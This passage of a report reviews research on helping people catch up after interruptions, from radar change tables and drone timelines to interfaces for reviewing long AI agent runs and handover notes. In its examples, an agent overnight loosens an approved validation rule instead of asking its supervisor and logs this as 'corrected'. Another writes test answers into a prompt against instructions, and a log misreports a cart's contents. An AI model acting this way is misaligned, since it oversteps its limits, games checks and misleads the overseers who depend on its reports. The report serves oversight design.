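### The experiment with instant replay

*Recovery from Interruptions to a Dynamic Monitoring Task* (St. John, Smallman and Manes, 2005) then compared CHEX with instant replay, which many people expected to work well. The researchers recruited 35 people from the public, local universities and their own company, and randomly assigned about seven to each of five displays.

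Each participant monitored about 50 aircraft in three 15-minute scenarios. A scenario contained 36 significant changes on average. About half were aircraft crossing one of three range rings around the participant's own ship, and these were the easiest to infer afterwards, because an aircraft just inside a ring has probably just crossed it. A quarter were new aircraft. The rest, such as a sudden loss of altitude or a turn towards the ship, were harder to spot. Participants had to select the aircraft and then the attribute that had changed, such as its range. The screen went blank without warning five times per scenario, three times for 30 seconds and twice for two minutes, while the aircraft kept moving.

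| Display | What it added to the map | Changes reported | Speed and errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map only | Nothing | About 60% | 17 seconds per change seen live, 23 after an interruption |
| Plain replay | A button that replayed events since the last interruption at 20 times speed | About 60% | 22 seconds live, 32 after an interruption |
| Replay with markers | Red triangles on changed aircraft, during the replay only | Nearly 80% | Fewer misses than with plain replay |
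| Markers alone | Red triangles that stayed until the participant reported the change | Nearly all | More errors than any other display |
| CHEX | The linked table | 100% | 1 second live, 10 after an interruption, and the fewest errors |

An error here means reporting an attribute that had not changed. The participants with markers alone made so many errors because a triangle shows which aircraft changed but not how, which left them to guess. The overnight dashboard would create the same problem if it turned its "0.4% skipped" figure red at 07:00. The supervisor would know that something had happened to the skip rate, but not that the agent had rewritten the rule behind it.

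The perfect score for CHEX is probably an upper limit. The tool's inventors tested it themselves, with few participants. More importantly, the table listed every change that participants had to report, with no false alarms, and each row described the change they had to select. Reporting a change was close to copying an answer from one part of the screen to another. St. John and colleagues acknowledge that automatic detection raises problems of reliability and trust, but this experiment did not include those problems.

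### Why replay did not help

At 20 times normal speed, a two-minute interruption takes six seconds to replay. Five or six changes happen in that time, so the viewer has to catch about one a second among 50 fast-moving aircraft. Replay lets people, in principle, watch a change happen instead of inferring it from its result. But they have to be looking at the right aircraft at the right moment. Change blindness shows that people lack this ability, so a turn towards the ship is no easier to see in a fast replay than it was live.

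Replay also takes time. It ran from the start of the last interruption to the present, so someone who pressed the button several minutes after returning also had to watch those minutes, and could not watch the live map while doing so. When St. John and colleagues analysed response times separately for ring crossings and less obvious changes, participants responded more slowly with plain replay than with any other display, including the map alone. They also reported only half of the changes that had happened during interruptions.

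Even so, participants kept using replay. Those with plain replay pressed the button 31 to 34 times per scenario, and those with marked replay 40 to 46 times, with no decline over the session. St. John and colleagues attribute this to what they call naive realism, a misplaced faith in displays that look like the real thing. That may be right for plain replay, but participants may also have kept using it because they had no other aid and might never have learned which changes they missed. Using marked replay was reasonable, because the markers appeared only during a replay and helped people detect changes.

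Replaying the overnight copy's eight hours at 20 times speed would take 24 minutes of the supervisor's remaining hour. A replay of the dashboard would not show the rule change.

### When a change table gets in the way

Finding changes was the main job in both CHEX experiments. In *Supporting dynamic change detection* (2016), Vallières, Hodgetts and colleagues tested whether a change table would still help people who had other work to do. They simulated the radar of a Canadian frigate and gave 51 students several jobs at once. The students classified each aircraft by counting how many of five attributes were threatening, judged how soon hostile aircraft would reach the ship, and fired missiles at them. They also had to watch for aircraft that turned hostile after being classified. The researchers gave 25 of the students a change table modelled on CHEX and gave the other 26 none. An eye tracker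 recorded where the students looked.

The table did not help. Students with it missed 14.9% of the critical changes and students without it missed 13.2%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Their speed did not differ significantly either. With the table, students more often looked at a change and still failed to act on it, although the statistical evidence for this shift is not strong. More hostile aircraft also hit the ship when students had the table, and they rated their mental load higher, at 7.2 out of 10 against 6.3 without it.

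The finding that students with the table looked at more changes without acting on them may be inflated. The researchers counted a change as seen if the student looked at either the aircraft or its row in the table, which gave these students an extra way to register a change. The effect was probably small, because they spent only 2.4% of their time looking at the table. The increase in hits on the ship is better evidence of harm because it does not depend on eye tracking.

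Vallières and colleagues then removed the other jobs. The computer now worked out the threat level of each aircraft, and 39 new students only had to press a button when one turned hostile. In this version, students who had the same table missed fewer changes, responded faster and reported less mental load than those without it. They looked at the table 11.5% of the time.

### What explains the conflicting results

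The CHEX and frigate studies differed in more than the number of jobs. The frigate table listed every change, critical or not. A four-minute scenario contained 33 changes, only 8 of them critical, and one change could add several rows. The original CHEX participants saw about 36 changes in 15 minutes, all of which mattered, and heard a soft pop when a new row appeared, whereas the frigate table was silent. Clutter and silence can't fully explain the frigate table's bad result, because the table was just as cluttered and silent in the single-job version, where it helped.

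The other jobs affected how much attention people could spare. Vallières and colleagues suggest that even a table nobody reads takes up attention, because the operator has to keep deciding whether to look at it. They also point out that the radar and the list of attributes were useful for every job, whereas the table was useful for only one. A busy person would sensibly favour the parts of the screen that help with several jobs.

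The rows also took more work to use in the busy version. A row might show that an aircraft had dropped to a low altitude, but whether this made the aircraft hostile depended on its four other attributes. In the single-job version, the student could select the aircraft and read its threat level directly. The table also had less to improve in the busy version, because at most ten aircraft were on the screen at once and the students had to keep rechecking them anyway. The rechecking may have led them to catch changes without meaning to. Vallières and colleagues note that students sometimes acted on a changed aircraft for another reason, which the program counted as detecting the change.

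The results suggest that a change table helps people whose main task is to find out what changed, if they can act on a row without much further work. It can do harm when they are already busy and the important rows are hard to find among the others. It is unclear how much filtering would reduce this harm, because none of these experiments varied filtering and workload separately.

### What the tools cost after an interruption

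In *Decision support and vulnerability to interruption in a dynamic multitasking environment*, Hodgetts, Tremblay and colleagues (2015) used the same frigate simulation to study interruptions directly. They gave 20 students a change table, 21 a temporal display and 21 no tool. The temporal display showed when each aircraft would reach the ship, so it covered the future rather than the past. In half of the four-minute scenarios, the screen went blank for 24 seconds while the students answered three questions about the mission.

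The researchers measured resumption lag as the time from the return of the display to the first mouse click. It averaged 2.15 seconds with no tool, 2.57 with the change table and 2.95 with the temporal display. Students also took longer over each decision in the first 20 seconds after returning. In the next 20 seconds, those without a tool were back to their earlier pace, while those with either tool still appeared somewhat slower, though that difference was not quite significant. Over whole scenarios, students with the temporal display defended the ship less well than students with no tool. Students with the change table also did less well, but that difference was not statistically significant.

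These results show the tools' drawbacks but very little about their possible benefits. Hodgetts and colleagues arranged the scenarios so that no aircraft turned hostile during the interruption, or for 20 seconds before and after it. This was a sensible way to isolate the effect of breaking someone's concentration. But it meant that the change table contained no critical changes for students to see when they returned, so they had an extra panel to deal with and could gain almost nothing from it.

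Resumption lag is also a narrow measure, because someone can click quickly and be wrong. A supervisor who spends an extra minute reading about the night's events has a longer lag but may make a better decision. An added half second, which matters when a missile is on its way, would hardly matter to the supervisor of the overnight copy.

### Timelines

A timeline places past events along an axis, usually with one row for each object or type of event. The viewer can see what happened while they were away, in what order and how long ago, without reading timestamps and comparing them with the clock. Some timelines also let the viewer select an event and jump to it in a replay.

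Scott, Mercier and colleagues (2006), in *Assisting Interruption Recovery in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, thought that replay had done badly in the CHEX research partly because people could not choose what to watch. Their own design let people choose, and marked events on the timeline with icons called bookmarks. In one version, selecting a bookmark showed the map as it was at that moment. The other version could also play any chosen period at about 10 times normal speed.

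Nine students supervised four drones for 35 minutes, some with one of these versions and some with neither. Six times they left for another room and spent about two minutes looking up places on an online map. Sometimes only one response was possible when they came back. At other times the best response depended on what had happened while they were away. For example, a danger zone might have drifted south onto a drone's route, so it was better to send the drone round the north side. A snapshot display would show where the zone was but not which way it was moving.

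Students with either version of the timeline reported 90% of the events they had missed, compared with 75% for students without it. This is promising, but only a trend with so few people. The timeline made no significant difference to how quickly they recovered. Scott and colleagues report that it significantly improved decisions in the simple situations, but the p-value was 0.102, above their significance threshold of 0.1. Decisions were no better in the complex situations, where knowledge of the past should have helped most.

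The students' behaviour is more informative than the averages. They usually scanned the bookmarks first and opened the replay when the situation was complex. They relied on the bookmarks for threats and targets, which were directly relevant to the mission, but found little use for those that marked routine changes in a drone's status. Several said the timeline was cluttered. Students who could only jump between bookmarks tended to recover from complex situations faster than those who could also play an animation, possibly because they skipped the uneventful periods.

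In *Mitigating Supervisory-level Interruptions in Mission Control Operations*, Scott, Wan and colleagues (2008) asked 12 young people, half of them in military officer training, to command a simulated team of drone operators protecting a convoy. Three large wall displays showed the mission, and a tablet computer beside them showed the timeline. Each participant left three times for a minute, but technical problems made the data from the third interruption unusable. The researchers found no significant benefit from the timeline for recovery time, decisions or the safety of the convoy. With the timeline, participants with military training took 25 seconds longer to recover, and the others took about one second longer.

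Part of the reason is that only two people touched the timeline at all, according to the log files. Participants found it distracting to look back and forth between the tablet and the walls. Most relied on their memory of the map, and half of all participants also made a mental note of the time when they left so they could look for newer messages when they returned. Scott and colleagues concluded that the timeline belonged on the main displays.

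Sasangohar (2009), a member of the team, pursued this idea in *Improving Interruption Recovery in Human-Supervisory Control (HSC)*, building the event markers into the main map display and having it automatically highlight strikes that were running late, so the commander did not need to select them first. The University of Waterloo's project page *Interruption Recovery Aids for Mission Control Operations* reports a better outcome from a later study, in which people recovered faster and more accurately with an interactive timeline. The page gives no figures and describes the timeline as on a peripheral display, so the result is not clear evidence that moving the timeline to the main display caused the improvement.

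### Design rules these results support

The best-supported rule is that a display should describe a change as well as mark it. Red triangles led people to the right aircraft, but they still had to guess what had changed, and pilots sometimes looked at a highlighted mode without understanding it. For the overnight copy, "validation rule changed by agent, 03:30" is better than a red light, and showing the old and new text of the rule side by side would be better still.

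A mark should also stay until someone has dealt with it. In the replay experiment, permanent markers led to fewer misses than markers that vanished when the replay ended. A ten-second highlight suits a pilot who is looking at the display, but anyone out of the room will miss it.

Designers should keep unimportant changes out of the list. The drone supervisors ignored routine status changes, and the frigate operators mostly ignored a table in which three quarters of the changes did not matter. Vallières and colleagues suggest ranking changes by importance, but warn that any automatic ranking will sometimes be wrong, and that people may then trust it too much or not at all. As a compromise, designers could hide the less important changes behind a filter that the supervisor can open, so that a bad ranking delays the discovery of an event but does not prevent it.

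The history should also be close to what it explains, or linked to it. With the plain list in the first CHEX experiment, people had to search the map for the right aircraft, and people hardly used the tablet timeline. But putting everything on the main display quickly clutters it, as happened with the red circles. CHEX avoided both problems by keeping the list at the side and marking the map only when someone selected a row.

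The best time to show the history is less clear. Hodgetts and colleagues suggest removing support tools just after an interruption, when workload is highest, and bringing them back gradually. St. John and Smallman found the opposite in a mission-supervision task, where showing new messages on the map immediately and keeping older ones available on request worked better. They propose accepting some clutter when a person has just come back, because catching up is then the main task. I expect the best timing depends on whether the person has to act within seconds.

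Replay is best kept for reviewing a short period around an event the supervisor has already found. The bookmark studies weakly support this, and none of the evidence supports using replay to search for events.

### How far a radar task resembles supervising an AI agent

The two cases are closely alike in some ways. In both, the situation changes while nobody is looking, and it is often hard to tell from the current state how it arose. Someone who approves actions for several agents at once is much like the frigate operator, who has too many jobs to give a history panel much attention. Someone who comes in at 07:00 to check on a single run is closer to the participants in the CHEX experiments, whose only task was to catch up.

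Radar operators were away for between 24 seconds and two minutes and could partly rely on their memory of the screen, but a supervisor may be away all night or may never have seen the run before. This makes a record of changes more valuable, because memory can't substitute for it. The supervisor can also usually pause an agent while reading, whereas a radar operator can't pause an incoming aircraft. A few extra seconds would then matter much less than they did in the frigate simulation, where they counted heavily against the tools.

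Changes in an agent's run are also harder to describe. A programmer can write rules for an aircraft's speed, course and altitude, but nobody can list in advance all the ways an agent might depart from what its supervisor wanted. Events in a run also tend to be connected. The agent loosened the validation rule because records were failing, and this made the skip rate fall. Most of the aircraft in these studies moved independently, so a table of separate rows lost little information. With the same kind of table for an agent's run, a supervisor may read every row and still not see that one change caused another.

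The comparison is weakest on detection, because CHEX was given a perfect list of changes. In a change table built from the flags in the earlier 10,000-step example, only about 15% of the rows would be useful. In the frigate simulation, 24% of the changes were critical, and the operators hardly looked at the table.

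## Laying out a long AI agent run for review

Interfaces for AI agents rarely include a change table. Most show the whole trace in chronological order, so the reader has to find the changes that matter.

Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research interface for an agent that uses a browser, runs code and handles files, has a typical layout. The user types a task and can edit the agent's plan before work begins. A column of text then fills with the steps of the plan, a line for each action and a short summary of each group of actions. The user can collapse a step to show only its summary. A second panel holds the live browser and screenshots taken at regular intervals, and an icon beside an action opens the matching screenshot. At the end, the agent adds a final answer and a summary of how it got there.

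This layout suits someone who follows the run as it happens, because the newest line is usually the one they need. Someone who comes back late has to guess which of many collapsed steps to open. In *Atlas*, Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 researchers and research engineers who use coding agents almost daily, for runs lasting from a few minutes to more than 19 hours. All of them had trouble reconstructing what an agent had decided and why. One found out by accident that an agent had limited an experiment to 20 samples instead of 2,000.

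Suh and colleagues argue that a log's length is only part of the problem. A chronological list makes it easy to see what happened next, but a returning reader may want to know which options the agent dropped, or which results depend on a doubtful choice. Those answers are scattered across distant entries that the reader has to remember and connect. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), a study of how people read language models' reasoning, found a similar difficulty. Participants called long traces repetitive and poorly structured, and lost track of the reasoning when the model corrected itself or branched off.

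The trace often contains evidence of a fault. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined failed runs and found that 72% contained something that contradicted the error before the run failed. In 88% of those cases, no agent acted on it. These figures describe oversights by agents rather than people, but they suggest that a reader who knew where to look could catch many faults. Rearranging the trace would not help with the 28% of runs that contained no such contradiction.

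### What people missed in the ordinary trace

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI with 12 people each. All participants worked at a large technology company and had some experience with agents.

In the first study, participants gave the agent three tasks to run at the same time. They could change the plan, take over the browser and try again. Excluding attempts that timed out or hit technical faults, participants working with the agent got one of nine pizza orders wrong, five of ten attempts to collect tuna recipes, and ten of twelve attempts to work out what a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium.

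The one failed pizza order shows how a trace can mislead an attentive reader. The participant had added two side dishes. According to the log, the agent had put three items in the cart. The participant read this and believed it, but the cart held only two. The log recorded what the agent claimed to have done, which nobody had independently checked.

The aquarium task failed for less visible reasons. In six attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none reached the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family did not live in Washington State, where residents have their own prices. Only two people noticed. One saw a question about it from Magentic-UI, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment. A supervisor who had been out of the room would have had to find the assumption in the trace, where it looked like any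 other step.

Many participants focused on the final result and opened the trace only if something looked odd. One noticed that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website and said this defeated the point, but trusted it anyway. Others wanted to see more clearly how a revised plan differed from the previous one, because the interface did not highlight the changes.

These results don't isolate the rate of missed errors, because they combine the agent's mistakes with the person's attempts to fix them. Participants were also managing three tasks in a one-hour session, and some knowingly accepted imperfect results. One noticed that a list meant to have six recipes had only five and decided that was probably enough.

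### A flowchart, citations and a specification

In the second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared three shorter ways to present a finished run. Participants imagined returning to a completed task and judged whether the answer was correct. Eight of them had also been in the first study. The full trace was available beside each design.

The flowchart showed the main actions as boxes joined by arrows, with a border around actions the agent repeated. The citation design was a paragraph that justified the answer, with underlined phrases that opened the supporting screenshots. The specification left out most of the process and listed the requirements a correct answer had to meet, with a tick for each one the agent had completed. It then listed the assumptions that affected the result. For a family's museum passes, one assumption might be that the family would bring no guests.

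| Design | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 427 seconds |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 294 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 542 seconds |

This is weak evidence that the specification is much better at exposing errors. The percentages correspond to 9, 12 and 15 correct judgments out of 23. Each design had its own three tasks, two with wrong answers and one with a right answer, so the flowchart may have had harder ones. Scoring also differed between tasks. Participants could reply that they had insufficient information, and the researchers accepted that reply for both of the wrong answers shown with citations, but for only one of the two shown with each other design. Participants also spent the longest on the specification, and might have caught more errors with the other designs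 if they had spent as long on them.

Preferences varied widely, but on average participants liked the specification best and the full Magentic-UI trace least. When eight of them ranked the same four options by how well each would help them check an answer, the full trace came first and the flowchart last. Participants seem to have disliked the detail but recognised that they needed it to check answers.

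### How a reasonable process leads to overreliance

Six of the 12 participants in the second study explained at least one mistaken judgment by saying the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote, "I think the overall process looks quite reasonable." Another accepted a wrong answer because the steps followed logically from the plan.

Their reasoning is understandable, since a bad process is often a sign of a bad answer. One participant correctly rejected a list of family hikes because the flowchart had no step for checking whether each reviewer had children. A process view can expose a missing step like this one, but it is much less useful when the agent carries out a sensible step badly. A flowchart that leaves out the details of execution shows the same "Look up the youth price" box whether the agent finds the price or makes one up.

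Supporting evidence can mislead in a similar way. Some participants accepted wrong answers because the display had a screenshot for every criterion they could think of. Others believed they had checked thoroughly but had not opened all the screenshots.

Two experiments on written explanations support parts of this account, although neither used agent runs. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026), 125 people each judged eight of a language model's answers to science and mathematics problems that most participants could not solve. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants earned a bonus for each correct judgment. Each of the five conditions had 25 participants. The last column below is calculated from the published precision and recall.

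| What participants saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| Arguments that the answer was right | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces persuade people without informing them, but their own figures are more favorable to the full trace. It raised acceptance of right answers by 15 percentage points and of wrong answers by only about two. However, it did not help people reject wrong answers, which is the supervisor's main job. Only showing the arguments on both sides noticeably helped with that, and even then people accepted nearly half of the wrong answers. With so few people per condition, the smaller differences could be due to chance.

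A process can also look reasonable because something is missing from it. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed each of 800 people a language model's moral judgment about a picture and a short scenario, with the model's reasoning. The researchers had altered many of the explanations. Participants flagged an error in 69% of explanations with a contradiction and 66% of those with an invented detail, but only 39% of those with a missing step. They also flagged 15.5% of the unaltered explanations, so some of that 39% was probably suspicion rather than detection. Moral judgments are more open to dispute than database copies, but readers of a trace also have to think of the missing step themselves.

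### Why leaving out the process confuses people

Participants found the specification disorienting. It came close to leaving out the process and showing only whether the result met the requirements, which a designer might do if the process misleads readers. One participant described the context as "very torn apart", and another did not know how to fit the separate items into a decision. Participants consulted the original trace eight times with the specification, four times with the flowchart and twice with the citations.

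Readers also use the order of events to work out how far an error spreads. One participant explained that an error early in a run makes everything after it unreliable. The citation design made this hard to judge because its paragraph could mention the last step first. In the overnight copy, a supervisor needs to know that the agent changed the rule at 03:30, because only the records it checked after that are suspect. A list of requirements without times would leave all the records in doubt.

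### Combining the specification with the trace

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues put the specification and the trace on one screen. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if that was unclear, or a red cross if something in the run contradicted it. Selecting a requirement or an assumption scrolled the trace to the relevant text and screenshot, and the links worked in the other direction too.

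Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary trace. Half the answers were wrong, and participants had a soft limit of five minutes each. The researchers balanced the order and the pairing of tasks with interfaces, so this comparison is fairer than the previous one.

People who correctly identified a wrong answer took 230 seconds on average with the new interface, compared with 271 with the ordinary trace. The study was too small to rule out chance. Overall accuracy rose only from 73% to 77%, or from 35 to 37 correct judgments out of 48. The published averages imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface, so the whole gain came from accepting two more right answers with the new one.

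When participants accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new interface, compared with 3.6 with the ordinary trace. With the new interface, they were also more confident on average when they missed an error than when they found one (4.2). The interval around the increase between interfaces is wide and barely excludes zero, but the direction is worrying because a confident supervisor has less reason than a doubtful one to ask a colleague or delay the next step.

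The green ticks may have contributed. The researchers wrote the specifications by hand from the agent's trace, and they ticked a requirement even when the trace wrongly reported it as complete. This imitates a real system with no independent source of information, and it displays the agent's mistake as a prominent sign of success. One participant noticed that a tick did not show degrees of confidence.

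The study may also underestimate how much the interface could help in everyday use. Participants could use the web freely, and many did the task themselves, which would narrow any difference between displays. But an automated version would make mistakes that careful researchers avoided in the requirements and assumptions, since even the best monitoring model in AgentMonBench did not reliably identify missing requirements.

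Participants liked the list of assumptions. It showed them choices that nobody had made explicitly, such as which prices to use, and pointed to other routes the agent could have taken. But a list can contain only the assumptions its writer noticed. Participants worried when the list was empty or very short, and several still could not tell whether the agent had searched thoroughly.

### A tree of directions the agent did not take

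Suh and colleagues took the idea of showing alternatives further with Atlas, a workspace for long research runs. Its main history display is a tree with the research goal at the root. Each node is one turn of the agent's work, and the branches show directions that the agent pursued, deferred or ruled out. Atlas shows why the agent ruled out a branch and keeps deferred branches open for later. Selecting a node opens a card that explains what the agent did, how the step was meant to serve the goal and which outputs it produced. Atlas can also arrange those outputs in six ways, including a table, a timeline and a graph of their dependencies.

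In a test of Atlas, 14 researchers each submitted two questions from their own work, and an agent investigated each one unattended. The runs lasted 84 minutes on average and produced about 170 papers, hypotheses, experiments and other outputs. A typical run had 16 turns, 22 deferred options and 6 ruled-out ones. Each researcher reviewed one run in Atlas and the other in an ordinary workspace with a chat log and a file viewer, spending about 20 minutes on each.

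The log in the ordinary workspace also recorded pursued, deferred and ruled-out paths, so Atlas differed in how it arranged this information. On seven-point scales, the median rating for understanding the agent's decisions was 6.0 with Atlas and 3.8 without it, and the median for making sense of the outputs was 6.0 with Atlas and 4.0 without it. Median workload, on a scale from 0 to 20, was 8.8 with Atlas and 12.0 without. All but one participant preferred Atlas overall, though three found it easier to keep their place in the ordinary workspace.

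Eight participants used the abandoned branches as a source of ideas for what to do next. The tree shows an option the agent dropped an hour ago beside the one it chose, so the reader can compare the two directly instead of searching a long chat log for the dropped option.

The ratings are self-reports, and Suh and colleagues say they did not establish whether Atlas makes checking more accurate. One of the three survey items on decisions asked whether participants could tell which directions the agent had considered but not pursued. The tree displays those directions, so a high rating shows that people saw the feature and found it readable. Nobody scored whether their account of the agent's decisions was right. Participants also felt more confident about their next steps, but the Magentic-UI results show that confidence can rise without better judgment. Some of the difference in workload may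 have come from the runs themselves, because those reviewed in Atlas averaged 151 outputs, compared with 190 for the others.

The tree also depends on what the agent writes about itself. In some phases of the work, the agent had instructions to list two or three deferred options per turn, with reasons. An agent told to supply alternatives will do so whether or not it seriously considered them, so the number of branches is a poor measure of how carefully it chose. The agent may also have written a reason only because it was told to. Two participants later looked in the tree for the reasoning behind a decision and could not find it.

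The best evidence that the tree can correct a mistake comes from a later trial, in which six participants used Atlas in their own work for about a week. One had understood from the chat summary that an experiment had run successfully, but the tree showed that the agent had failed to retrieve the intended dataset. This is a single self-reported case, but supervisors need to catch this kind of error. It also concerns what happened in the run, whereas most of the survey asked how well people felt they understood the run.

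Other new layouts also have little evidence behind them. *AgentTrails* (2026) converts a log into a provenance graph and can merge the graphs of several runs, which might help a reader spot an unusual run. In *Graph of Trace* (2026), experts gave a graph of a scientific agent's work an average of 4.43 for interpretability, and gave raw dialogue, logs and code 2.51 for usability. These ratings cover different qualities, and neither measures how well people find errors. *ReTrace* (2025) tested accuracy, but its questions were too easy to show a difference between the layouts. People judged 17 of 18 answers correctly with a raw reasoning trace, 16 with a timeline and 17 with a diagram of nested blocks.

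### Finding facts faster

In *AgentGUI*, Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly people could find facts in a finished run, which is a narrower and more objective measure. AgentGUI is an open-source interface that shows several agents as workers at desks in a cartoon office. For each agent, it has a feed that separates reasoning from tool calls, a chart of the time spent on each activity, a list of files, and a view of the commands the agent ran.

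Eight participants each read two runs of 19 to 40 minutes, one in AgentGUI and one in the dashboard that came with the agent. They answered 14 or 15 questions per run about what the agent did, how it spent its time, what files it produced, which commands it ran and what went wrong. Both interfaces contained the same categories of information. The questions came with guidance on where to look, so the test would not depend on knowing the interface.

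Participants took 90 seconds per question with AgentGUI and 145 with the dashboard. They saved the most time on questions about files and how the agent used its time, for which AgentGUI had dedicated views. Accuracy was also higher with AgentGUI, at 93% against 80%, although one low score of 50% with the dashboard accounts for part of that gap. The sample of eight people was small and, as the researchers acknowledge, rather uniform. But the differences were statistically significant, and the timing does not depend on participants' opinions of their own understanding.

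However, a supervisor rarely has a list of good questions. In one of the test runs, the agent had to improve a prompt for answering medical questions, and it wrote the answers to the practice questions into the prompt, which the instructions forbade. It scored 100% on those questions and 42% on new ones. Someone asked whether the prompt contained answers could find out quickly in a well-organised interface, but the timings don't show whether someone told only to review the run would think to check.

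### What the three evaluations measured

| | Magentic-UI, third study | Atlas | AgentGUI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 12 | 14 | 8 |
| What they did | Judged whether an answer was right | Explored runs on their own research questions | Answered set questions about a run |
| Main measures | Correct judgments, time and confidence | Ratings of understanding and workload | Time and correct answers |
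| Result against an ordinary display | Same number of wrong answers accepted, possibly faster error finding, higher confidence | Higher ratings and lower workload | 38% less time and higher accuracy |
| Did they have to notice an unannounced error? | Yes | They looked for questionable decisions, but nobody scored them | No |

The results are compatible. Reorganising a trace seems to make it quicker to search and more comfortable to read, but that doesn't ensure that a person will notice an error they weren't looking for. The one controlled comparison that tested this found no improvement. It was also the least favourable comparison for a new display, because its participants could redo the work themselves. A supervisor usually can't redo a whole night of copying, so the choice of display might help or hurt more on long runs.

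### The overnight copy in three layouts

The same facts about the overnight copy look quite different in each layout. In the usual chronological list, with one step expanded, the supervisor might see this at 07:00:

```
1  Connect to both databases                           done
2  Copy and validate the records                       92%
     23:00  Copied records, all checks passing
     02:10  Copied records, some skipped
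     03:30  Corrected the validation rule
     03:31  Copied records, all checks passing
3  Write the final report                              waiting
```

The list shows the order of events, and a careful reader can find the rule change. But the agent's word "corrected" makes the change sound like routine maintenance, and the line is no more prominent than those around it. Collapsing step 2 hides the line. The list also doesn't show that the agent could have done anything else.

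A tree puts the decision at the centre:

```
Copy all customer records before morning
  └─ Copy and validate under the approved rule
       └─ 02:10  More records than usual fail
            ├─ 03:30  Loosen the rule and continue     PURSUED
            ├─ Set the failing records aside           DEFERRED
            └─ Stop and ask the supervisor             RULED OUT
                 reason: would delay the copy
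```

The tree shows the supervisor that the agent changed the rule in response to the failures, which separate rows in a change table would not show. It also shows a remedy: the failing records can still be set aside at 07:00, while the old database exists. The tree does not establish whether loosening the rule was wrong, and if the agent never recorded the other two options, the change would appear as the next step on a single, reasonable-looking path.

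A table of requirements and assumptions leaves out most of the story and asks what has to be true for the copy to be safe:

| Requirement or assumption | Status at 07:00 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement: every copied record passes the rule that the supervisor approved | Contradicted since 03:30 | 9 of the next 1,000 records fail the old rule |
| Requirement: the copy is complete before the old database is deleted | Unknown | 92% copied; deletion at 08:00 |
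| Assumption: the old rule was rejecting good records | Unchecked | Nobody has inspected the failing records |

Of the three, only the table leads the supervisor to inspect the failing records before 08:00. Its value depends heavily on how the first row is worded. If the requirement were "every copied record passes validation", the agent's report would justify a green tick, and the table would be a more reassuring version of the 07:00 dashboard. To prevent this, someone should write the requirements before the run starts, and a program the agent cannot edit should fill in their status. Each row also needs a link to the point in the tree or list where its status changed, so the supervisor can see which records the problem affects.

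## Written summaries and handover notes

Someone who takes over a running system usually gets a prose summary from a colleague or, increasingly, a language model. Prose can connect facts that a table keeps in separate rows, for example that an agent loosened a rule because records were failing.

A useful summary or handover note covers what changed, what someone tried and abandoned, what is still unresolved, what should happen next, and what to do if it doesn't. Writers easily forget abandoned attempts because these often leave no trace in the system, but a newcomer who doesn't know about them may waste an hour repeating one. The newcomer also needs instructions for when things go wrong, because they may have to act before they understand the system as well as the writer does.

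### Handovers in high-risk work

In *Handoff strategies in settings with high consequences for failure* (2004), Patterson, Roth and colleagues looked for 21 handover strategies in field notes from space shuttle mission control, two Canadian nuclear power plants, a US railway dispatch centre and an ambulance dispatch centre in Toronto. They found 19 of them in at least one setting. In every handover they observed, the two people talked face to face and the newcomer could ask questions. Newcomers also looked over the current displays and read recent log entries.

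Mission control had the most thorough handovers. The outgoing controller wrote a one-paragraph summary of the shift before the handover. The two controllers then overlapped for an hour so the outgoing one could correct misunderstandings. Controllers also passed on their team's position on possible changes of plan. One outgoing controller thought a power unit with a hydraulic leak should be turned off during re-entry, although the decision was to leave it on. If anyone reconsidered that decision on the next shift, the incoming controller could recommend turning the unit off and explain why. Sensor records would have shown the leak but not the team's view of what to do about it.

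In 16 handovers between shuttle controllers, eight of the 75 questions, such as "Do you know that for sure?", were meant to catch errors. The reader of a written note can't ask its absent author that, so the note has to state how the writer knows each thing. A supervisor can question an AI agent, but the agent's answer is also a self-report.

Patterson and colleagues never saw a receiver read the information back for the sender to check, or people cover the topics in the same order every time. This doesn't show that either practice is useless, because they did not test whether any of the strategies worked, and they were reusing notes that observers had mostly taken for other purposes. They recommended automated logs of sensor changes only as a supplement to conversation, because the logs of the time did not highlight significant changes, unexpected events or urgent priorities.

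### The I-PASS hospital trial

Hospitals have since tested I-PASS, a handover format that includes both missing practices. The name stands for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency plans, and synthesis by receiver. The contingency plans set out what to do if a foreseeable problem occurs. In the synthesis, the receiver reads back the main points.

In *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program*, Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2014) studied nine hospitals in the United States and Canada that introduced the I-PASS handoff programme for doctors in training on children's wards. They measured errors for six months, spent six months introducing the programme, and then measured errors over the same six months a year later. Research nurses searched for suspected errors, and two physicians classified each one without knowing which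 period it came from. The study covered 10,740 admissions.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Medical errors per 100 admissions | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Preventable harm from care, events per 100 admissions | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Non-preventable harm from care, events per 100 admissions | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| Minutes of spoken handover per patient | 2.4 | 2.5 |

Errors fell by 23% and preventable harm by 30%. Non-preventable harm, which better handovers should not affect, hardly changed, which makes it less likely that the later patients were just easier to treat. But there was no control group, so other improvements at the hospitals may have contributed. The nurses also knew which period they were searching. Errors in history-taking and physical examination fell from 43 to none, a drop so complete that a change in what the nurses recorded might explain part of it.

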